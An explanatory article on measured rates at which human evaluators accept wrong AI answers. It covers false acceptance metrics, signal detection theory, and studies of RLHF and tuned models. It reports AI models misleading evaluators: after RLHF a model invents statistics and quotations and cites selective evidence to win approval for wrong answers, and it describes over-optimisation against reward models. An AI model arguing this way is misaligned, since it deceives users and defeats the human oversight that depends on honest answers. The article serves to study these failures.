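# How often people accept wrong AI answers: measured rates across task types

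## How false acceptance is measured

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong AI answers that evaluators judge to be correct. An evaluator is anyone who judges whether an AI output is correct, such as a paid rater or a programmer checking generated code. Researchers have measured the rate on trivia and puzzles, questions about long texts, computer programs, maths solutions and summaries, mostly under time limits. They disagree about whether a standard method of training language models, the systems behind chatbots, has increased the rate.

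In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave students of computer science and electronic engineering ten minutes to judge a Python program that a small language model had written for a competitive-programming problem. One evaluator wrote four tests, saw the program pass all four and reported being 100% sure that it was correct. The program passed 26.8% of the larger set of tests in the dataset that supplied the problem.

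To call that approval a mistake, the researchers needed a verdict they trusted more than the evaluator's, known as a gold label. Wen and colleagues checked programs against APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. People had written the tests without a time limit, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. For questions about long texts, they used QuALITY, a dataset in which three to five people, also untimed, had determined the answer to each question. Gold labels can be wrong. For example, if the tests miss a bug, a faulty program counts as correct, and an evaluator who spots the bug counts as mistaken.

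### Four rates from one table

Suppose evaluators judge 100 answers, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong by the gold label. They approve 54 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

Four rates come out of this table:

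- Approval rate: everything approved, divided by everything judged. 72/100 = 72%.
- Evaluation error rate: every judgement that disagrees with the gold label, in either direction, divided by everything judged. (18 + 6)/100 = 24%.
- False acceptance rate: wrong answers approved, divided by all wrong answers. 18/40 = 45%. Wen and colleagues call this the human false positive rate.
- Share of approved answers that are wrong: 18/72 = 25%.

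The last two are easy to confuse because both are based on the same 18 answers. The 45% is the share of wrong answers that evaluators approve. The 25% is the share of approved answers that are wrong, and it depends heavily on how often the model errs. If the same evaluators, who approve 90% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, checked 1,000 answers from a model that errs 4% of the time, they would approve 864 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so about 2% of the approved answers would be wrong. If the model erred 80% of the time, as a model might on very hard questions, they would approve 180 right answers and 360 wrong ones. Two thirds of the approved answers would then be wrong, even though the false acceptance rate would still be 45%.

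The evaluation error rate can mislead in the other direction. Someone who approves everything from the model that is wrong 4% of the time has an evaluation error rate of 4% but a false acceptance rate of 100%.

Which way of using an AI is more accurate can depend on how often the AI is wrong. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes, and compared two methods. In the first, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the second, a person and the AI judge separately, and a second person breaks any tie. The second method was 10.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. If those two gaps stayed the same, the first method would become more accurate once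 the AI erred in a little under half of the cases.

### The chance rate

How bad a false acceptance rate of 45% is depends on the rate that random guessing would produce. When an evaluator must choose between two options and the model has argued for one of them, guessing accepts half of the wrong answers, so 45% is only slightly better than chance.

An "unsure" option lowers the measured rate of false acceptance. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators to rate their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and counted only 75% and 100% as approval. Someone who clicks at random on that scale accepts 40% of the wrong answers, so a measured rate of 45% would be slightly worse than guessing. Someone who always clicks 50%, or "unsure", accepts none.

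Which chance rate is fair depends on whether evaluators use the middle option, and pay affects that. For programs, Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one when the evaluator claimed full confidence, $4 and $2 when the evaluator claimed 75% confidence, and $2 for "unsure". An evaluator who was guessing could therefore expect $5 from claiming certainty and $2 from answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues chose these payments to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the confidence levels as true probabilities. When evaluators avoid the middle option, the chance rate moves back towards 50%.

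All of this assumes a guesser who leans neither way. Real evaluators lean.

### Discrimination and leniency

Two evaluators can have the same false acceptance rate for different reasons. One has poor discrimination, so right and wrong answers look alike to them. The other can often tell the difference but is lenient and accepts doubtful answers.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements on noisy evidence, separates discrimination from leniency. It assumes that each answer gives the evaluator an impression of how right it looks. Right answers look better on average, but the two groups overlap, because some wrong answers look excellent and some right ones look odd. The evaluator approves every answer that looks right enough to pass a threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the two groups, and leniency is how low the threshold is. Langer, Baum and Schlicker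 (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying this theory to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness.

Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives a worked example from memory research, in which participants say whether they have seen a face before. Participant A recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. Participant B recognises 98% of the old faces and wrongly claims 50% of the new ones. B looks worse, with 74% correct overall against A's 84%. Yet their memories are equally good on this theory, and B just says "yes" more readily. The standard measures are

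d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

where H is the share of "yes" cases correctly called "yes", F is the share of "no" cases wrongly called "yes", and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The first measure is discrimination and the second is the position of the bar, with negative values meaning lenient. A and B both have a d′ of 2.0, while c is 0 for A and −1 for B.

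For people who check AI answers, H is the share of right answers they approve and F is the false acceptance rate. The evaluators in the invented table, with an H of 90% and an F of 45%, have a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of about −0.6, so they are moderately good at telling right answers from wrong ones but approve answers readily. A second group that approved 45% of both right and wrong answers would have the same false acceptance rate but a d′ of zero. A study has to show its evaluators right answers as well as wrong ones to distinguish these two groups.

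In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked members of the American public to read a question, a model's answer and the model's explanation, then estimate the probability that the answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 on multiple-choice exam questions and a version of GPT-4o on trivia. To measure how well participants could tell right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. Participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The score for the models' internal confidence, which participants could not see, was about 0.75 to 0.78.

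Participants also accepted answers readily. On the multiple-choice questions, they went along with the model's answer in 82% of responses, though the two models were right only about half the time. In a second experiment, longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answer but did not improve their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (0.54 with long explanations, 0.57 with a bare statement of how sure the model was).

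People can also be too strict. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, when the AI contradicted a person's first judgement, people switched to its answer in only 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. The formulas above give a d′ of roughly 0.4, which is weak discrimination, and a high threshold for accepting advice. The false acceptance rate was only 20% partly because these people rejected most of the AI's advice, including 66% of the correct advice.

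A lenient evaluator can demand more evidence before approving an answer, but will then reject some right answers. An evaluator who is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones needs something that brings in new information, such as more time, better tools or more expertise. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models that check other models' work, where the choice is between a more capable checker and a recalibrated one, but the study had no human participants.

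Recruitment also affects how lenient a study's evaluators are. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people to judge answers about long texts, gave them a training round, and dropped ten for low accuracy, especially those who agreed blindly with whatever the model argued. Their figures come from the 35 who remained, and an unscreened crowd would probably accept more wrong answers.

### Time limits, matched questions and percentage points

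Most of these experiments impose a time limit because most real checking happens under one. Wen and colleagues point out that much of the human feedback developers rely on comes from untrained, anonymous users who may spend a minute on a judgement. With unlimited time, an evaluator could read the whole text or write thirty tests, as was done to produce the gold labels, but this is impractical for rating outputs in bulk. The time and skill needed to establish whether an answer is right are its verification cost, and a time limit restricts how much of the necessary checking an evaluator can do.

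The time limits are tight enough to affect the results. Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes for a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take an ordinary reader perhaps 15 minutes to read, and evaluators used all three. For programs they allowed ten minutes, and evaluators used a little over nine on average. A false acceptance rate therefore applies only to the time limit it was measured under, and a rate from a 45-second task can't be used for a ten-minute one.

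When two models are compared, the newer one can have a higher false acceptance rate even if it is no more persuasive. If it correctly answers the easy questions that the older model got wrong, its remaining errors are on harder questions, where errors are harder to spot. Wen and colleagues dealt with this by computing the rate only on questions that both of their models got wrong. They also hid from evaluators which model had produced an output, and let nobody judge the same question twice.

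Matching works best where there is only one way to be wrong. The questions about long texts had two options each, so two models that were both wrong had chosen the same option and differed only in their supporting arguments. Matching works less well for programs, which can be wrong in many ways. For the problem with the 26.8% program above, the comparison model's program was also wrong, and it failed all of the dataset's tests and the first test an evaluator wrote. Both programs have the same gold label, though the comparison model's was plainly easier to catch.

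Matching also reduces the sample size. Wen and colleagues drew 250 questions per task, and both models had got about 100 of them wrong. A rate measured on 100 wrong answers has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way from sampling alone. The matched questions are probably harder than the average question a model gets wrong, so the rate on them may not hold for all of its errors.

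A change in these rates can be reported in percentage points or as a relative change, and mixing the two can reverse a comparison. The abstract by Wen and colleagues reports that false positive rates increased "by 24.1%" for questions about long texts and "by 18.3%" for programs, and both figures are percentage points. The rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for the texts, a relative rise of about 59%, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for the programs, a relative rise of about 62%. The increase was therefore larger for the texts in percentage points but larger for the programs in relative terms.

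### Why training on approval could raise the rate

Those two rises are measured from before to after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as having three parts. Developers collect human preferences, typically by showing people two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts people's preferences and scores each response. Then they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty that stops it from drifting too far from where it started. The score is a proxy for human preference, which is itself a proxy for correctness. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which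 the score kept rising during training while a more reliable measure of quality rose and then fell. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this over-optimisation.

A model can get more approval by being right more often or by being more convincing when it is wrong. The invented evaluators in the earlier example approve 72% of answers. Approval would rise to 78% if the model cut its errors from 40% to about 27% of answers, or if its error rate stayed at 40% and the false acceptance rate rose from 45% to 60%. Training that rewards only approval does not favour the first change over the second.

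A language model that scores highly with a reward model won't necessarily fool people. It might exploit a quirk of the reward model that no human shares, and people would then reject the output. False acceptance rises only if the reward model has learned weaknesses that evaluators also have, such as a preference for confident argument or a habit of testing programs on simple inputs. Wen and colleagues argue that this happened in their experiments. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts, accepts that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but attributes much of the measured effect to faults in how those particular models were trained.

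## Short answers on five kinds of task

Wen and colleagues measured false acceptance on two kinds of task, with different evaluators and time limits for each, so any difference in rates could come from the task or the conditions. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) used one questionnaire for short answers from five kinds of task, which kept the response format the same. Its models date from 2020 to 2023, and the most capable is GPT-4.

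### The tasks and the difficulty scale

| Task | What the model has to do | Items | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two whole numbers of 1 to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | Unscramble 3 to 20 letters into an English word | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| City geography | Name the most populous city within a given distance of another city | 2,341 | How obscure the city in the question is |
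| Science | Answer a multiple-choice question | 1,544 | People's ratings of the questions |
| Text transformations | Extract, reorder or reformat information, such as the entries in an agenda | 730 | Length of input and output, and the number of edits between them |

The science questions come from two existing collections. One covers basic science, and the other consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answer. The text transformations cover 73 jobs, with ten items each. Zhou and colleagues gave the models every item in 15 wordings.

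The five measures in the last column use different units, so 12 carries can't be compared with 12 letters. To get a common scale, the researchers surveyed people about how hard various items looked, and for each task they kept the measure that best matched people's expectations. They then fitted a two-parameter S-shaped (logistic) curve to convert that measure into a number from 0 to 100, which is the percentage of ordinary people who would fail the item, as estimated by people like them.

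Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35 on this scale, and adding a 22-digit number to a 20-digit one scores 99. Unscrambling "ngiotuq" scores 50, and pulling the domain out of an email address scores 39. City geography is much harder for people. The three examples the researchers published all score above 91, including a question about the largest city within 27 km of Toronto. The "easy" city questions are probably easy only compared with other city questions. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the scores come from a sample of people's guesses, so small differences between scores mean little.

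### What evaluators caught and what they missed

For a second survey, the researchers recruited evaluators through Prolific, a website where members of the public take part in studies for pay. Most were not experts in the subjects the questions covered. They earned £9 an hour, and the researchers describe no bonus for correct verdicts like the one Wen and colleagues paid. The main article gives no time limit.

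Each evaluator saw a model's output and marked it as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or chose "unsure". An avoidant output doesn't answer the question, for example because the model refuses, makes excuses, says it doesn't know, or produces irrelevant text. An evaluator choosing at random would accept a quarter of the wrong answers. The gold labels came from simple pattern-matching rules, because the models had produced about 4.2 million answers, too many to mark by hand.

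Zhou and colleagues looked for a "safe operating region", a range of difficulty in which the model rarely errs and people catch the errors it does make. They found one for easy additions and a wider one for anagrams, but none for city geography, science or text transformations. Their explanation is that answers to easy additions and to anagrams are generally easy to check.

Anagrams show this most clearly, because they can be very hard to solve but still easy to check. One published example, "elmtweoascnednkg", has a difficulty score of 97. Few people would find the answer, "acknowledgements", but anyone who sees it can match its sixteen letters to those in the question. Checking requires only knowledge of English spelling, and it takes about as long for a wrong answer as for a right one.

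Additions are different because checking one means redoing the sum. A person can do that quickly for five-digit numbers. Numbers of 20 digits or more take longer and require pencil and paper, and an evaluator who compares only the first and last few digits will miss an error in the middle. This fits the result that only easy additions were safe.

Wrong answers to city geography questions are hard for an evaluator to spot. Confirming the largest city within 98 km of Altea, Spain, takes a map and a list of populations, and a wrong answer can still be a real city in the right part of the country. The harder science questions are also difficult to check. One asks for the two missing reagents in a chemical reaction and offers four options that look equally plausible to someone without a chemistry degree.

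The text transformations are the most surprising failure, because many of the questions contain everything the evaluator needs. One example supplies a conference agenda with two keynote talks and asks the model to cut 15 minutes from each. Everything between the keynotes should then start 15 minutes earlier, and everything after the second should start 30 minutes earlier. If a model moved every later entry by only 15 minutes, the timetable would look fine but be wrong from mid-afternoon onwards, and an evaluator would have to work through the times to notice. The item scores only 55 for difficulty, so a typical person could probably do it, but checking an answer properly takes nearly as much work as producing one. Another example asks for an alphabetical list of the drugs a patient takes, from a medical note that also names drugs the patient can't take. A list that wrongly included one of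 those would look normal.

### How high the rates were

Zhou and colleagues plot the evaluators' mistakes as curves against difficulty, and their main text gives no percentages for the separate tasks. A range of 10% to 40% circulated afterwards, and reporters disagreed about what it meant.

Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers* gives 10% to 40% as the share of wrong answers that people took to be right, which is the false acceptance rate. Landymore's *The Most Sophisticated AIs Are Most Likely to Lie, Worrying Research Finds* instead describes the same range as how often people misjudged whether answers were accurate. That is the evaluation error rate, which also includes right answers that people rejected. Both articles quote interviews that researchers gave to *Nature*, whose own news story is probably the source of the range.

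Engadget's version is probably closer to the truth. The figure in the *Nature* article highlights wrong answers that people judged correct, and Landymore wrongly lists o1, a later OpenAI model, among those studied. A third possibility is that the 10% to 40% range is a share of all answers, right and wrong. In their main text, Zhou and colleagues describe the quantity of interest as how often, among outputs that did answer the question, people believed a wrong one, which read literally means dividing by all the answers. In the previous section's invented table, where evaluators approved 18 wrong answers out of 100 judged, that rate would be 18%, compared with a false acceptance rate of 45%. If the 10% to 40% range uses this denominator, the real false acceptance rates were higher.

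With a denominator of this kind, the low value in a safe region could come from evaluators catching most errors or from the model making few. For anagrams, careful evaluators are the better explanation, because even the strongest GPT models failed on some simple anagrams, so people had errors to catch. For easy additions, the low value may come partly from the better models seldom getting them wrong.

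According to Engadget, José Hernández-Orallo, who led the project, concluded that "Humans are not able to supervise these models". Wout Schellaert, a co-author, says in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that user supervision is not the solution, because people rely too much on models and can't recognise wrong results. These conclusions are stronger than the range supports. If people accepted 10% to 40% of the wrong answers, they did not accept the other 60% to 90%, either rejecting them or choosing another option. Whether that is good supervision depends on how many right answers they also turned down, which the main text doesn't report.

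The evidence better supports a weaker version of the conclusion. Even a 10% false acceptance rate is too high for work in which a single error has serious consequences. Except on easy additions and anagrams, the researchers found no level of difficulty at which an ordinary person's approval was a reliable safeguard.

### Hard questions did not make people more careful

People can tell which questions are hard. In the difficulty survey, their expectations followed features such as the number of letters in an anagram, and these features also predict how often the models fail. A sensible evaluator would therefore ask for more evidence before approving the answer to a 20-digit sum or a question about an obscure town.

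Zhou and colleagues found that the models made more errors as questions got harder, but evaluators did not reject answers more often. In signal detection terms, the evaluators kept roughly the same threshold for accepting an answer when they had good reason to raise it, so the share of approved answers that are wrong must rise with difficulty.

The researchers call this over-reliance, but the evaluators may have been less careless than that suggests. The difficulty scale measures how likely a person is to fail, and people don't expect computers to fail at the same things people do. Someone who knows that a pocket calculator can easily do a 50-digit sum that a person would find tedious may see no reason to distrust a chatbot's answer to it. Experience with the models can encourage this belief. Zhou and colleagues describe how early models failed at simple sums, so nobody used them for arithmetic.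 Later models could add numbers of more than 50 digits but still got a much simpler sum wrong if the user phrased it a certain way.

The evidence that people recognise difficulty and the evidence that they fail to act on it also come from separate surveys. The researchers infer that evaluators noticed how difficult the items were. This is plausible, but a person checking an answer may not stop to think about how hard the question was.

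Checking only the answers to hard questions would still have missed many errors, because the models also made mistakes on questions that people find easy, a pattern the researchers call difficulty discordance. No model in Meta's LLaMA family got 60% of the easiest items right on any of the five tasks. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. The one clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

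### Fewer refusals and more wrong answers

The study also compared raw language models, trained only to continue text, with tuned models, trained further to follow instructions (the researchers call these "shaped-up"). Tuned models were right more often, but they were also wrong more often because they stopped avoiding questions. The raw models often produced text that nobody could read as an answer, whereas the tuned models gave recognizable but wrong answers.

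Avoidance fell most in OpenAI's GPT family. It dropped sharply from the smallest GPT-3 model to text-davinci-003, which was tuned with RLHF, rose a little with GPT-3.5-turbo and had almost disappeared by GPT-4. The fall was smaller but still clear in the LLaMA family. Models also did not refuse much more often as questions got harder, although refusals would be most useful on hard questions. Some tuned models admitted they did not know the answer instead of producing nonsense. Zhou and colleagues count this as progress, but it happened too rarely to make up for the overall fall in avoidance.

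To separate the effect of tuning from that of size, the study compared nine pairs of models, three from LLaMA and six from BLOOM, an openly developed family. The two models in each pair had the same size and initial training data, but only one had been tuned. The tuned models avoided far fewer questions and gave far more wrong answers. Among the untuned models, larger ones also gave more wrong answers than smaller ones, so size contributed too.

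RLHF can't be the whole cause. The LLaMA models in these pairs went through it, but for the BLOOM models the researchers list only fine-tuning on a large mixture of tasks, with no human feedback. Training a model to respond to instructions may be enough to make it answer when it should decline. Human feedback could strengthen this tendency because, as the researchers point out, tuning has usually penalised answers that hedge or sound uncertain.

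As a result, evaluators have more errors to catch, even if each error is no more convincing than before. Suppose a raw model and a tuned model are each asked 100 questions. The raw model gets 20 right and 20 wrong and avoids 60, while the tuned model gets 50 right and 40 wrong and avoids 10. Suppose also that evaluators never mistake an avoidant output for a correct answer, and that their false acceptance rate is 30% for both models. They then approve 6 wrong answers from the raw model and 12 from the tuned one.

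In the same example, if a researcher counted avoidant outputs as wrong answers, the raw model would have 80 failures, of which evaluators accepted 6, and the tuned model would have 50, of which they accepted 12. The false acceptance rate would appear to rise from 7.5% to 24%, although evaluators treated each kind of output exactly as before. Any before-and-after figure for tuning therefore depends on how researchers counted refusals and gibberish.

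Zhou and colleagues made no such comparison with human judgements. Their main article breaks down the evaluators' verdicts by task and difficulty, but not by whether the model was raw or tuned. It supports the claim that tuned models give people more plausible wrong answers to judge, but it can't show whether people accept a larger share of them. Wen and colleagues tested that second claim.

### Criticism and newer models

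Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia, one of four outside experts who commented on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), called it rigorous but noted that the participants were not experts in the fields they judged. This hardly matters for anagrams but matters most for science, where a chemist would probably reject wrong answers that a member of the public would accept. Zhou and colleagues accept the limitation and explain that they wanted one population for all five tasks so that the difficulty scores would be comparable.

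Andreas Kaltenbrunner, from the same university, objected to the choice of tasks, arguing that anagrams, additions and city questions are unusually hard for language models and that few people use a chatbot for them. This is a fair point about how often errors occur in ordinary use, but it is weaker against the comparison between tasks, which depends on some answers being easy to check and others not. The text transformations also resemble everyday office work, and the researchers found no safe region there either.

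The age of the models drew the most criticism. Pablo Haya Coll, of the Autonomous University of Madrid, pointed out that the journal had received the article in June 2023 and published it more than a year later. By then OpenAI had released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Haya tried some of the article's example prompts on it and found that it did significantly better on problems that GPT-4 had failed. He expected the conclusions to carry over to GPT-4o and Llama 3, which use much the same approach as their predecessors, but not necessarily to o1.

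In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of failures by four models from 2024: o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. o1-preview unscrambled a 19-letter anagram of "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some of the hardest questions, o1-preview and o1-mini spent 50 to 140 seconds reasoning and then gave a wrong answer instead of replying that they couldn't solve the problem. Rewording a question could still turn a right answer into a wrong one.

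These examples are compatible with Haya's test, because a model can make far fewer mistakes than GPT-4 and still make some strange ones. The researchers call them anecdotal and picked them to show that the problems persist, so the examples don't measure how common the failures are. No human evaluators took part. Most people would catch the "mummy" error, since "mummy" has three m's and the question has two.

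People may also check less as models improve. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises the worry that users might stop checking facts once AI is accurate often enough, but gives no measured rate.

In two experiments, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told evaluators that a model was correct most of the time but not always, and tested simple procedures meant to help them judge its answers. The procedures gave no overall advantage. In one experiment, showing people arguments for both possible answers improved their accuracy when the model was wrong. In the other, evaluators searched online and became more confident in the model's answers, even incorrect ones. City geography and science are the tasks where an ordinary person would need to look things up, so web access might help evaluators less on these tasks than it seems.

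## Questions about a long story, judged in three minutes

The text transformations that Zhou and colleagues tested often came with everything an evaluator needed, yet people still missed errors. Questions about a long story are harder to check because the evaluator has the evidence but must find it in 5,000 tokens of prose. In the reading-comprehension half of their study, Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes to decide whether a model had answered such a question correctly.

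### The experiment

QuALITY, the dataset they used, consists of multiple-choice questions about long passages, many of them old science-fiction stories. The question writers had read the whole passage. Readers with no time limit settled the right answers and picked the wrong option they found most tempting. Another group answered with only 45 seconds of access to the passage.

Each question has four options. Wen and colleagues kept the right one and the wrong one with the most votes, so every wrong answer in their experiment is plausible. The model had to choose one of the two and write an argument for it.

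The model was Llama-2-7B, a small model that Meta released openly in 2023. The researchers fine-tuned it on 531 examples of answers with arguments, then applied RLHF in two separate runs with different reward models. They trained a task-specific reward model for the first run on 8,525 examples of people's verdicts on answers and arguments about QuALITY passages. They trained a general reward model for the second on 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, see replies from two models and pick the better one. Those visitors were mostly not judging reading comprehension.

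The 35 evaluators who passed the screening were native English speakers hired on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Each saw the question, both options, the model's answer and argument, and the full passage, then picked a confidence level and typed a reason. A correct verdict earned $3 and any other verdict $1.50, so an evaluator who guessed could expect $2.25. Only confidence above 50% counted as approval.

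### What RLHF did to the rates

| | Task-specific reward model | General reward model |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Evaluation error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
| Change in share of right answers | Almost none | Almost none |

Both columns start from the same model, but their starting rates differ. This is probably because Wen and colleagues chose most of the questions by comparing the model before and after training, so each reward model led to a different set of questions.

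Both runs raised the evaluators' approval rate but hardly improved the model's answers. A developer who looked only at the approval rate would have concluded that both runs improved the model.

Each false acceptance rate is based on about 100 wrong answers, so its margin of error is about ten points either way, twice the standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100). For the measured rate of 41.0%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 51%, and for 65.1%, anywhere from about 56% to 74%. The difference between the two rates has a larger margin, about 13 points, so the measured rise of 24.1 points could reflect a true rise as small as 11 or as large as 37. For the general reward model, the rise of 23.5 points has nearly the same margin.

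This calculation treats every judgement as independent, which is not quite right. The same questions appear before and after RLHF, which probably makes the comparison more precise. Each evaluator also judged several answers, so a few gullible people could have affected the result. Wen and colleagues checked for this by comparing each evaluator's error rate before and after RLHF. The rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model and for 76% with the general one, and the average rise was statistically significant in both cases (p = 0.003).

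Before RLHF, the evaluators accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers, at best slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. After RLHF, they accepted 65% to 70%, which is clearly worse than guessing and even further above the 40% expected from clicking at random on the confidence scale.

People could have accepted that many wrong answers because they had become more trusting in general, in which case they would also have approved more right answers. We can check this with the other figures in the table. Approving more wrong answers raises both the approval rate and the evaluation error rate, while approving more right answers raises the approval rate but lowers the error rate. If the share of right answers stayed the same, as it nearly did, the increase in approved wrong answers, as a share of all answers, is half the sum of the changes in the two rates. The increase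 in approved right answers is half of what remains after subtracting the change in the error rate from the change in the approval rate.

For the task-specific reward model, this gives (6.0 + 15.6)/2 = 10.8 and (6.0 − 15.6)/2 = −4.8. Out of every 100 answers, evaluators approved about 11 more wrong ones and 5 fewer right ones. They became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which greater leniency can't explain. With the general reward model, they approved about 8 more wrong answers and only 1 more right one.

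The evaluation error rate of 58.5% supports the same reading. These evaluators would have done better by guessing at random, which gives a 50% error rate whatever the model did.

After RLHF, evaluators also gave more of the wrong answers the top rating, 100% confidence that the answer was correct.

Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the model that was rewarded only for choosing the right option. On a subset of 160 questions, the false acceptance rate rose much less than it had with the two reward models. The model's explanations, which this training did not reward, were generally unconvincing, so evaluators often answered "unsure". The critique in ICLR Blogposts, discussed in a later section, disputes whether RLHF as such caused the rise in the main experiment. Whatever the cause, the rates still measure how evaluators judged the answers.

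### Why three minutes is not enough to read the passage

A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 16 minutes to read at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used QuALITY stories that averaged 27,700 characters or 6,300 tokens, which is 4.4 characters per token. At that rate, 5,000 tokens is about 22,000 characters, or about 4,000 words if an English word takes up about five and a half characters with its space.

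At that speed, a person reads 750 words in three minutes, less than a fifth of the passage. Evaluators also had to read the question, the options and the model's argument. The argument in Wen and colleagues' picture of their interface is about 150 words long, which takes more than half a minute to read. After reading all this, an evaluator has time for perhaps 500 words of the passage, or an eighth, and still has to type a reason. Reading the whole passage in three minutes would require more than 1,300 words a minute, about five times the normal speed.

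Evaluators therefore had to search the passage instead of reading it. If the model quoted a sentence, they could look for it and reject the argument if it wasn't there. But it usually matters more whether something elsewhere in the story contradicts the answer, and that is hard to check by searching. The evaluator doesn't know what words to look for, and finding no contradiction in an eighth of the text is weak evidence about the rest.

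A little more time would probably not have helped much. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a QuALITY passage. Accuracy differed negligibly between limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds in a pilot, and workers who spent longer on average were no more accurate. But people with unlimited time and the full text answer about 89% of QuALITY's hard questions correctly, while most people with 45 seconds get them wrong.

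These results suggest that accuracy stays flat while people can only skim and rises once they have time to read properly. Three minutes is probably too short for accuracy to rise. None of these studies included a limit of ten or fifteen minutes, so the point where accuracy starts to rise is unknown.

### How the wrong answers persuaded people

Wen and colleagues compared the model's arguments with the reasons evaluators typed. The model made up evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the answer, and evaluators noticed. After RLHF, evaluators found it more convincing.

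One question asked what redirecting funds towards open-access journals, which anyone can read for free, could do. The right answer was that it could improve the publications overall, but the model chose the other option, that publishers would end up with more money. Before RLHF, it argued that publishers would no longer need to charge readers, so they could spend the money from subscriptions, which they would in fact no longer receive.

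After RLHF, the model supported the same wrong option with what looked like quotations from the passage, complete with researchers' names and figures, including gains of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy and $16 billion a year for the American one. The evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

Wen and colleagues classify these statistics as fabricated. Even if they were real, they would not support the answer, because they describe gains to whole economies and the question is about publishers' income. An evaluator could have spotted that without reading the passage. The names and numbers apparently made the argument look well supported, and the evaluator did not check whether they were relevant to the question.

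Other arguments used real quotations. One question is whether the Belphins, the rulers in one story, are robots (the right answer) or an alien race. After RLHF, the model chose aliens and quoted lines about the Belphins coming from beyond the stars. Searching for those lines would only have confirmed that they were in the story. To reject the answer, an evaluator needed to find the evidence that the Belphins were machines, which the argument left out.

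RLHF also made the model's arguments more consistent with its chosen answer. Before RLHF, the model sometimes argued for one option and then concluded in favour of the other, which evaluators could catch by reading to the end. This tended not to happen afterwards.

The remaining errors of reasoning were harder to see. For example, one question was about hybrid journals, which publish some articles free and keep others behind a paywall. The model's argument was that these journals follow "green" open access because they let authors pay to make an article free. Authors can pay for this, but an article made free by the journal itself is "gold" open access. In green open access, authors post a copy somewhere else, such as a university archive. The evaluator, who may not have known the difference, thought the logic was reasonable.

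This fits the reading-time calculation. People who don't have time to read the passage have to look for flaws in the argument, such as contradictions or irrelevant quotations. RLHF removed many of these flaws but left those that take outside knowledge or a full reading to detect. Wen and colleagues give examples of each technique but no counts, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the higher rates.

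### When judges also see the case for the right answer

Evaluators in this experiment read only one side. By contrast, judges in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) read arguments for both answer options, one right and one wrong. Freelancers wrote the arguments, and those who wrote the counter-arguments earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their side, with a larger bonus if that side was wrong. Judges had five minutes and access to the passage.

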